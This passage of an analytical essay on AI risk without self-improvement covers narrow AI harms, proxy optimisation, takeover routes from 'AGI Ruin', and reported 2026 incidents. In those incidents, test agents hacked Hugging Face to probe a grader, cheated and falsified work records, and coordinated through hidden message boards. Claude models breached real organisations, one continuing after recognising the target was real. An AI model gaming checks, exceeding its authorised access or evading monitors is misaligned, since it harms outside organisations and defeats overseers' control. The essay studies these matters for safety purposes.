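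AlphaFold is a somewhat harder case for Yudkowsky than a board game because it deals with real molecules. It learned to predict protein shapes from protein data, though one might have expected the task to require a general understanding of chemistry, or even some ability to do science. How human scientists solve a problem is therefore an unreliable guide to how general an AI must be to solve it.

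Yudkowsky could reply that all of these examples are too easy, and that an AI that designs new molecular machines would be a better test than one that predicts the structures of existing proteins.

### Could an AI be superhuman at just one kind of engineering?

People who find this plausible can describe how such a system might work. A developer would train a network to reproduce the equations of quantum mechanics for a few atoms, then combine several of these networks to simulate larger structures. An engineer would drag atoms into position on a screen, and a search program would adjust the design to make a tiny motor more efficient or a logic gate smaller. The training would involve equations and atoms, with no information about people except what one could infer from the software's design.

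They also argue that humans are a misleading example. The human genome is too small to contain separate instructions for every science, so evolution had to produce a brain that could learn all of them. A large neural network has much more room, so it might store great skill at one task without the general reasoning a human would need for it.

The opposing view is that by the time an AI can design working molecular machines, it will also be superhuman at hacking and good at predicting what its operators will do. On this view, the design program is the easy part, and somebody still has to decide what to build, find a way to manufacture it and work out why the first prototype failed. An AI that did all of this would have to make plans unlike any it had practised, and that ability would also help it plan in other fields.

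A limited ability to generalise could also make an AI less safe. Developers might teach it to behave well on easy tasks, where mistakes do little harm. If its skills do not carry over well to new situations, its good behaviour may not either.

*When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI systems will have a mix of superhuman, human-level and below-human abilities, because each ability improves at its own rate. When an AI first reaches human level in all the skills a task requires, it will probably already be well above human level in some of them.

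An AI that could design molecular machines would therefore probably be superhuman at some of the skills the job requires. If those include writing software and running long projects, the AI could be dangerous well outside engineering. But if the job is mostly geometry and chemistry, the AI might be no better than an average person at breaking into a computer, and much worse at lying. The post's argument gives no reason to expect great skill at things the task does not require.

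### Fixed tasks and open-ended research

What a task requires of an AI depends a great deal on how quickly the AI can find out whether it was right. Suppose an AI needs ten million attempts to learn to design something by trial and error. If each attempt is a one-second simulation, a developer with 1,000 computers can finish the training in less than three hours. If each attempt is a day-long laboratory experiment, the training takes about 27 years, even with 1,000 laboratories.

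With fast simulations, a system can learn one task with almost no prior knowledge, as AlphaZero did. When experiments are slow, it has to learn far more from each result, and the obvious way is to use knowledge from other areas. A human chemist may need only a few failed experiments to find a fault because she knows about impurities, badly calibrated instruments and colleagues' labelling mistakes. An AI with the same few experiments would benefit from knowing these things too. This is the best reason to expect skill in open-ended research, where even the right question is uncertain, to spread to general planning and knowledge of the world.

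The language models that practised maths and programming, where feedback is easy to get, improved in other fields too, so such feedback does not keep a system narrow by itself. But these models began with broad knowledge and could take in and produce almost any text. AlphaZero and AlphaFold had fixed kinds of input and output as well as plentiful feedback, which came from the rules of chess for AlphaZero and from decades of laboratory work on proteins for AlphaFold. These conditions probably allowed them to become so good without becoming general.

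Engineering problems that seem to need a general scientist can come within reach of a narrow system. For example, a narrow system may become able to design parts for molecular machines if someone builds an accurate simulator that takes little compute to run. Someone or something would still have to decide which machine is worth building and explain why a real one behaves differently from the simulation. A developer who wanted only a superhuman engineer could leave that work to people, but the project would be much slower.

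## How specialised systems can do great harm in their own field

Narrow AI systems can be dangerous without improving themselves. Someone could ask a system that is superhuman only at engineering to design a weapon. Narrow systems can also do harm that nobody intended. A fast automatic system might malfunction and do damage before anyone can stop it, or thousands of systems might each pursue a slightly wrong target for years.

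These harms differ in size. A serious harm might bankrupt a company or kill thousands of people, but the rest of the world would carry on and could learn from it. A catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky warns about would kill a large part of humanity or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. It is fairly easy to show that narrow systems can cause serious harm, but much harder to show that they could cause a catastrophe.

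### Biological and chemical design models

Scientists use specialised models to design proteins, drug molecules and, more recently, whole viral genomes. Most of these models, like AlphaFold, are narrow systems, but they can be used for many purposes. To make a safe medicine, a chemist has to know what harms the human body, and that knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an early demonstration. The organisers of an arms-control conference had invited the drug developer Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to talk about how people might misuse AI in its field. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's researchers had never considered this before. They tried misusing their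 own software, which generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted.

The software stayed under its users' control throughout, so watching for a loss of control would not prevent this kind of misuse.

In 2025, researchers used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Generative AI had already been used to design molecules, but never anything on the scale of a genome. The virus infects bacteria, not humans, so it is far from being a weapon.

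Biology matters more than chemistry for the risk of catastrophe because killing many more people with a poison takes much more of it, while a contagious virus multiplies as it spreads. This is probably why the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a briefing for US lawmakers, focuses on preventing pathogens that could cause mass casualties worldwide. The briefing rates the present risks as low but warns that both AI and biology are changing rapidly. It covers both general models and those trained mainly on biological data.

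The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards against misuse. Another study it cites rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the best-performing tools therefore had high potential for misuse and were fully open source, and developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

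General AI also makes narrow tools easier to use. Someone who could not operate a protein-design program can now ask a general-purpose agent in ordinary language to run it. There is little research on how much this helps, especially for novices. But a developer who keeps a biological model narrow cannot assume that only biologists will be able to use it.

### Does laboratory skill limit misuse?

A design can't hurt anyone until someone obtains the equipment and materials and carries out the difficult procedures needed to make it. Some experts expect these steps to remain serious obstacles for novices. AI-generated designs also often fail to work, so someone has to test them in a laboratory.

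*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested the argument about skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks were a safe stand-in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off.

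Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists. It does not rule out a moderate effect, because so few people succeeded in either group. Two more successes among the chatbot users would have put them ahead. Specialists and forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with chatbots and 12% without, and the researchers had chosen the trial's size based on even higher rates. The researchers later calculated that a trial like theirs would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

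People who had chatbots got better partial results. They did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them kept human cells growing, compared with 55% of the others, although that difference just missed statistical significance. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

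The trial's chatbots included OpenAI's o3. In a separate study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology procedures. A model can therefore beat most experts on a written test and still be little help to a beginner in the lab. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The chatbots also often gave them incorrect genetic sequences.

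The trial was in some ways easier than real misuse, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models and their users are both improving. The trial also tested general chatbots, not specialised design models. A trained virologist already has the skills these novices lacked, and might need only a better design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out before the trial's results, describes an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly helps malicious experts or malicious novices.

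Some experts have since become more worried. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that AI's growing ability at tasks such as designing pathogens is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. This is expert judgement, not a measurement like the trial, but it takes newer models into account.

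For a catastrophe to happen this way, someone would need a design for a pathogen that spreads well between people, the skill to make it and the wish to release it. Public health defences would then have to fail. Specialised models may be starting to help with the design, but they help much less with the skill and do not supply the motive. Governments can strengthen the defences, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and AI may help to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. A narrow biological model could therefore contribute to a catastrophe, but the evidence so far is a better reason to take the possibility seriously than to accept any particular estimate of how likely it is.

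### Fast systems with authority to act

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in a program that only sent orders to stock markets. The firm had left an unused, defective function in the program, and an incorrectly installed update activated it. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the program could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 from customers.

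Knight Capital's faulty trading system sent about 1,500 orders a second and lost the firm roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the error pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

Knight had chances to prevent this. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The firm's risk-monitoring tool had no link to the ordering system, so it could not stop the orders when they exceeded the firm's limits, according to Quimbee's summary for law students, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The orders kept going out while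 technicians looked for the fault.

Knight's program was ordinary, very narrow software that learned nothing and had no goals of its own. It did so much damage because it was fast and the firm had authorised it to trade without human approval. An AI trading system with the same authority could fail just as quickly, for instance if market conditions were unlike anything in its training data.

The accident was not a catastrophe, for reasons that also have little to do with how clever the program was. The comparison below is with an imaginary missile-warning system that can launch a nuclear strike without human approval:

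| | Knight Capital's program | Imaginary missile-warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single action | A bad trade | A nuclear strike |
| Can people undo it? | Partly, by selling the shares again | No |
| How others react | They take the other side of the trade | They retaliate |
| Time available to stop it | The firm survived a 45-minute fault | Perhaps no time at all after launch |

The missile-warning system could be every bit as narrow as Knight's program. It would need only to mistake something harmless for an attack.

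Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear warning system has a 1% chance each year of producing a convincing false alarm. If it can launch missiles by itself, the chance of an accidental nuclear strike over 30 years is about 26%. If officers check every alarm and catch 19 out of 20 false ones, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If they have so little time that they catch only half, it is about 14%. The system is equally narrow in all three cases, and the difference in risk comes from how much authority people give it and how well they check its alarms.

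People might be too cautious to give a machine this much authority. In an early 2021 post about the risks of narrow AI, Richard Ngo considered a related worry that a single AI might come to run a vital service such as the electricity grid, so that one bug could do enormous damage. He thought this was a predictable problem that ordinary precautions would handle, especially since many people already distrust AI. Knight's unread emails are a reason to be a little less confident in such precautions, although people would presumably be more careful with nuclear weapons than with a trading program.

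Ngo was more concerned that AI could make war between great powers more likely. A narrow system could do this even if it worked perfectly. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If one country built an AI that could reliably find another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis it might fire first.

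Military use is probably the clearest way a truly narrow system could cause a catastrophe. The destructive power would come from weapons people had already built, so the system would not need to be intelligent enough to invent any.

### Optimising what is easy to measure

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slower kind of disaster in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). He assumed people had failed to build AI systems that reliably try to do what their users intend.

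Machine learning works best when developers can measure success quickly. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and see which ones work, but there is no quick way to measure whether they have helped Bob decide if Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano expected AI to make people much better at the first kind of task than the second. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise the satisfaction people report than to help them live well.

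A proxy is a measure that stands in for something people care about. People use proxies all the time, often with good results. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores for education and step counts for health, and examines the conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm.

A made-up police department shows how a proxy can go wrong. The department has 100 officers, and its city has 1,000 crimes a year, all of which victims report. An officer on patrol prevents 2 crimes a year. An officer who discourages victims from reporting crimes prevents none, but removes 5 a year from the statistics. If every officer patrols, reported and actual crime both fall to 800. If every officer discourages victims, reported crime falls to 500 while actual crime stays at 1,000.

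A police program that considers only where to send patrols will do some good by minimising reported crime, because it can lower the number only by preventing crimes. A more capable program that considers everything officers could do will recommend discouraging victims from reporting crimes. So a proxy such as reported crime can work well for years and then stop working because the system pursuing it has improved.

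In this example, keeping the program narrow greatly limits the damage it can do. A program that can output only patrol routes cannot instruct officers to intimidate anyone, though it might still learn to send patrols where officers would record the fewest crimes.

Christiano imagined this happening throughout society. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own more and more on paper, but advisers would mislead them about what their money was achieving. Police forces would hide their failures, and legislators would create the impression of solving problems. People would notice some of this and correct it by choosing better measures or banning particular abuses. Eventually the system would become too complicated for unaided people to correct, so they would hand that job to AI as well and judge the results by another proxy.

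People might never all agree that something had gone badly wrong. Many would get richer for a while. A country that tried to stop would fall behind economically and militarily. By the end, people would still hold their official positions but would no longer have any real influence over where society was going.

### Ngo's objections and Christiano's reply

In his 2021 post, Ngo treated Christiano's story as an argument about narrow AI and found it unconvincing. He thought such an exceptional claim needed much more evidence than half a blog post. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm, and that people tend to restrict it when the harm becomes obvious. For example, Google's search engine optimises for easily measured targets but has still given people far better access to information.

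His main objection was that the worst behaviour in the story requires more than narrow ability. A system cannot easily learn extortion by trial and error if it has to wait months to find out whether a scheme leads to an arrest. Hiding a police force's failures from journalists and researchers would take planning and a broad understanding of people. A system that could do this would be a general, misaligned agent, which is a different and more familiar worry.

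Ngo also doubted that competition would force people to hand over so much power. Big technology companies have large cash reserves, and governments already regulate finance and healthcare to prevent much smaller harms. A more automated economy might be easier to understand, because officials could measure more of it. If millions of systems pursue different goals, their effects may partly cancel out.

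Christiano replied that his argument was about systems pursuing easily measured objectives and that he had not meant to write about narrow systems. He considered it mostly a separate matter whether the systems were narrow or acted as agents. The systems he had in mind could understand the world in detail. People would do the trial and error, choosing among systems by their measured results without understanding how they worked. Ngo then added a note to his post saying that he had apparently misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed his criticism.

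Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about how much human influence would shrink. Ngo pointed out that someone could have made a similar argument a few centuries ago, warning that machines would overtake human muscle, which they did, to most people's benefit. Christiano answered that physical power is about equally useful for any long-term goal, whereas AI reasoning may be much easier to apply to some goals than others. He accepted that people could benefit enormously from AI, but he worried that their share of influence over the future could fall even as they became richer.

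Christiano and Ngo also disagreed about how training on short tasks would affect behaviour over long periods. Christiano suggested that a system which had learned to plan days in terms of hours, and weeks in terms of days, might then plan for years while still pursuing the measurable goals of its training. Ngo thought that a system able to generalise this well might also learn subtler goals from instructions, as people do in a new job. Christiano regarded this as an open empirical question.

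The exchange mostly supports Ngo on narrow AI. When Ngo brought up Facebook's news feed, Christiano said that it did not steer the future in any meaningful way, even if it increased political polarisation. He compared it to a toaster steering the world towards more toast. Many systems like the news feed could do serious harm by making people angrier, worse informed or less free. But Christiano's argument about a permanent loss of control applies to much broader systems. It does not depend on those systems improving themselves, though he thought faster progress would make the problem worse.

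A gradual loss of control would be a catastrophe only if people could not reverse it. YouTube's recommendation system originally maximised clicks, but the company later changed it to account for what viewers said they valued. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo most harms of this kind. If they could no longer do so, he expected them to lose nearly everything, perhaps to AI-controlled armies. Christiano agreed that the period he had described might be brief, and that a takeover by robots could follow within about a year.

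He returned to the question of reversal on the podcast AXRP (2021), imagining that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that did not want people to undo the change. Together the AIs could stop people from undoing it, whereas a news feed cannot stop its owner from replacing it.

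## How a capable system could be dangerous without improving itself

Christiano's 100 billion AI employees were general agents, but none had to rewrite its own code. A single frozen model could supply such a workforce, since a developer can run the same weights on many computers at once.

### What gives a frozen agent its power

As an invented example, suppose a model works ten times as fast as a skilled person and never stops. In a week, one copy does 1,680 hours of work, or 42 ordinary working weeks. A thousand copies do more than 800 years of work in the same week. The gain is much smaller for work that has to wait for a laboratory experiment, and a thousand copies of the same model may all get stuck on the same problem.

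Running a model many times also makes its rare behaviour likely to occur. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 20,000, a tester who watches 1,000 runs probably won't see it. If customers start a million runs a day, it will happen about 50 times daily.

What the copies can affect depends on what people connect them to, such as a web browser or an email account. If they can also keep notes, one copy's notes can help another copy or even a different model. A group of copies can therefore do better in its second week than in its first, though deleting the notes would undo the gain.

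Cooperation between copies can matter more than the number of copies. In the earlier ten-step example, a lone copy with a 70% chance at each step completes the plan 2.8% of the time. If three copies each attempt the whole plan separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8%. If they share their progress, so that each step needs only one success among the three, the chance is 76%. Both figures for three copies assume that the copies fail independently, which copies of one model often won't. People could also detect the messages that the copies send each other.

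### Which routes in *AGI Ruin* need self-improvement

The third item in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* lists five examples of systems that Yudkowsky thinks would kill everyone if they were misaligned:

| Route | What the system is able to do | Does it need self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Build microscopic machines, with its operators' permission | No |
| (b) | Build them without permission, by getting onto the internet and paying a person to help | No |
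| (c) | Get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on other people's computers | Yes, in a successor |
| (d) | Manipulate people as if they were machinery, through any two-way contact with them | No |
| (e) | Improve itself until it can do (b) or (d) | Yes |

A system whose weights never change could still take three of the five routes. Ruling out self-improvement would block (c) and (e), but (e) is only a way of reaching (b) or (d), and a developer might also reach those by training the system for longer.

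All five assume abilities that no AI has demonstrated. Nobody has built the kind of machines Yudkowsky describes, and no AI can steer people as reliably as an engineer controls a machine. So the list shows that a catastrophe does not logically require self-improvement, but it does not show that ordinary training will produce a system this capable.

Yudkowsky uses microscopic machines as his example of how a powerful system could stop depending on human infrastructure. A frozen agent that could not do this would still need people to run power stations and chip factories. It might seize control of a country or do terrible damage, but if it killed everyone, it would soon stop running too.

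In the third item, he mainly argues that people can learn a lot from the failures of weak systems, but not from a failure that kills everyone. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked, and that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". This problem applies to a frozen model as much as to one that rewrites itself.

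### Taking power or building a successor

Salib argued that an AI might avoid building a more capable successor because the successor's goals could differ from its own. Some people accept this but conclude, more pessimistically than he did, that such reluctance would not protect anyone if the AI could take power before it could build a successor that shared its goals. They think this is possible because nobody knows how to align a more capable AI, but people already know how to break into computers, make money and persuade one another. Sable, the fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, becomes dangerous before it can build a successor that shares its goals.

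The argument compares two abilities that nobody has measured. Being able to persuade some people and break into some computers is far from being able to control the world. An AI might also accept a successor that mostly shared its goals, which could be easier to build than one that shared them completely.

A common reply is that an AI's reluctance to improve itself makes little difference, because developers will make the improvements themselves, as Anthropic already does with Claude's help. Their work could even put a misaligned AI under time pressure. If they plan to replace it with a model that has other goals, it has to act soon or lose its chance. An AI that acts early is weaker and more likely to fail in public, so people might get a warning that a more patient AI would not have given them.

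### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

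The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were from this group. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected an automatic grader to read the records of their work and reject answers obtained this way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

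The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They went from a single server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network in less than 13 hours. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

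Notes and cooperation were important throughout. The agent that started the main message board had an impossible task. About ten hours later, it gave its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent then directed work by hundreds of others. After one agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others were using or extending it within hours. Some agents that were running out of budget tried experiments likely to ruin their own results so that the rest could learn from them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that a lone agent could not have run some of these experiments.

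The agents often cooperated clumsily. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead, and another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. By the end of the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the grader they imagined.

The weights were very probably fixed during the attack. OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, which normally leave a model's weights unchanged, and Wijk and colleagues' timeline doesn't mention any agent changing a model's weights. But training had already shaped the behaviour. Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in May. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing computer systems outside their tasks, and that this probing became more common over part of one training run. The model responsible for most of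 the attack came partly from that run. OpenAI had accidentally made it more dangerous through ordinary training, so self-improvement wasn't necessary.

Deleting the notes did little good because the habit was in the weights. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced one of its internal systems, which had been broken into earlier, and this erased an older message board. It restarted the tests the next day, and within about 20 hours agents had set up another message board. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the same internal system.

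The test conditions made an attack much more likely. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, switched off some of its usual safeguards and allowed some agents far more computation than its customers can buy. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, but the difference is large.

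OpenAI set the inquiry's scope and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on site, and their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them with internet access.

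In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour, before the hosting site automatically removed it. The third case involved an unreleased research model.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged by this, but three incidents in different tests are too few to establish a trend.

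Anthropic's account does not mention the weights, but they were presumably fixed, since these were also evaluation runs. The company found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That assessment seems fair for the research model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company.

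Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Still, neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

No one died in these incidents, and no agent was trying to take power. The incidents are strong evidence that frozen models can break into real organisations and that large numbers of them can work together without permission, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had goals beyond passing a test.

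### Does planning far ahead give AI a decisive advantage?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expected AI to be far better than people at tasks with quick, clear results, such as writing a piece of software, but to have much less of an advantage at steering a company or a country over many years. They argued that distant outcomes depend on so many accidents that extra intelligence helps less and less. Similarly, a much better computer might let a weather forecaster predict a few days further ahead, but not a few years.

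Barak and Edelman pointed out that chief executives are not usually the most intelligent people in the population. If long-range decisions depend less on raw intelligence, people could keep making those decisions and use AI for short tasks. They might then be able to compete with an AI that has long-range plans.

The evidence from chief executives is fairly weak. They tend to be cleverer than average, but they also need years of experience, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. Their high pay suggests that good long-range decisions are valuable. An AI could combine high intelligence with records of far more business decisions than any one person could study.

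An AI might also learn to plan far ahead when nobody wants it to. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards code that performs well in its first hour. Some versions of the AI earn the reward by hiding faults, such as by deleting error reports. Months later the company discovers this and trains the AI not to do it. The new training favours versions that stop hiding faults, but also versions that hide them so well that the company never finds out. To hide a fault permanently, the AI has to consider what people might discover months from now.

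OpenAI found an example of how this could begin. During training, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program got hold of the original and copied it, and the training rewarded the result. In July, some agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full inquiry, adds that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic grader and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

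Companies have good reason to prevent an AI from hiding its faults, since hidden faults cost them money. Barak and Edelman's view is more plausible if those costs appear early and the company corrects the cause, and less plausible if the cheapest fix just makes the problem harder to see.

The July attack partly supports them, because the agents showed little long-range strategy and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. But the attack took only days. A system can do serious harm without planning a decade ahead, though it might need to plan that far to keep power afterwards.

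### Defenders with AI of their own

People could use AI to defend themselves against a dangerous AI. OpenAI, for example, already has a system in which one model checks another's riskier actions and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on records from July, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

Detection helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI has since announced more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access.

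Defenders also need models as good as the attackers'. Willison sees the July attack as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. If the best models are available only inside a few companies, everyone else has to defend against them with weaker ones.

A defending AI may be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to review them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They found no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. AI defenders are therefore a good defence against a few misaligned systems, but a much weaker one if most systems share the same fault.

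### Removing agency instead of generality

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", named after an idealised scientist who only wants to understand the world. It could be as general as developers liked, but it would have no goals, and it would explain data and answer questions without choosing actions. Narrow AI is almost the opposite, because its knowledge is limited but it may still be free to act.

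The design has two main parts. The first generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The second answers a question by combining the answers that the different theories give, with more weight on the more probable theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum covers every theory. Nobody could list them all, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate the result.

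A language model first learns to continue text as the people who wrote it might, and it can pick up their aims and methods of persuasion. The Scientist AI would instead treat people's statements as evidence to explain. If a minister says that a tax cut worked, it would record that the minister said so and estimate separately whether the tax cut worked.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the probability was too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one theory is 80% likely and gives a 0.1% chance of harm, while another is 20% likely and gives a 10% chance. The combined risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, even though the risk is only 0.1%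 under the more likely theory.

If the design worked, it would prevent much of what happened in July. A system that only estimates probabilities has no reason to break into a company to pass a test, or to leave notes for later copies of itself. Developers would train it only to give accurate probabilities, so it would also avoid one of Yudkowsky's objections to tool AI, that a planner may choose its words for their effect on the reader. They would have to be careful with self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money.

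Researchers don't yet know whether training can produce a very capable predictor without also producing goals. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape control just by producing text for them to read. That ability would matter less in a system without goals, but its developers would need good evidence that it had none.

Even if they had that evidence, people could still act on the Scientist AI's answers. Someone could ask which of 100 possible actions would be most likely to increase a company's profits, carry out the best one, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this, much like the "master program" that Tallinn described to Karnofsky. Together, the program and the Scientist AI would form an agent without any need to change the Scientist AI's weights.

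Removing agency would therefore protect people from goals that arise inside the AI, but not from goals that a user supplies. The system could refuse to answer dangerous questions, but anyone with a copy of the weights could try to remove the refusals. The guardrail also has to be in use. OpenAI had switched off safeguards in July to measure what its models could do, and a Scientist AI could have stopped the attack only if OpenAI had left it running and told it which computers belonged to the test.

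## Whether developers will keep their systems narrow

OpenAI had an ordinary reason for switching off its safeguards, and a company may have equally ordinary reasons for making a narrow system broader.

Suppose a company sells an AI that finds tumours in X-rays. Hospitals ask whether it could also write the report, then whether it could book the follow-up appointment and answer the patient's questions. Each addition is useful and none seems dangerous, so even a company with no competitors may end up selling a fairly general system. Another company might be happy with its tumour detector until a rival takes its customers by offering something broader. People who doubt that AI will stay narrow usually have one of these two cases in mind. In both, a careful developer gives up its restraint. The fifth item of *AGI Ruin* is instead about what other developers do while the careful one holds back.

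### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Karnofsky proposed that AI should do the calculating and people should do the acting. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later updated), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that this arrangement will lose to agents because they are more useful and also become more intelligent, which puts pressure on people who build and buy AI to choose them.

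Gwern's argument about usefulness starts with speed, where Amdahl's law applies again. If human approval takes up half the time that a high-speed trading program needs for each decision, no improvement to the program can make the firm more than twice as fast. A competitor that removes the approval step doesn't have this limit. Gwern was not very surprised by Knight Capital's losses, because no trading firm could put many people in the loop and still make a profit.

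As a program improves, the human may start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the programs suggest moves and picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

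Customers also rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver asks for a route because she wants to get somewhere, so a car that drives her there is better than a map. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly says that today's AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters or the risk that someone hacks a whole fleet of drones might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

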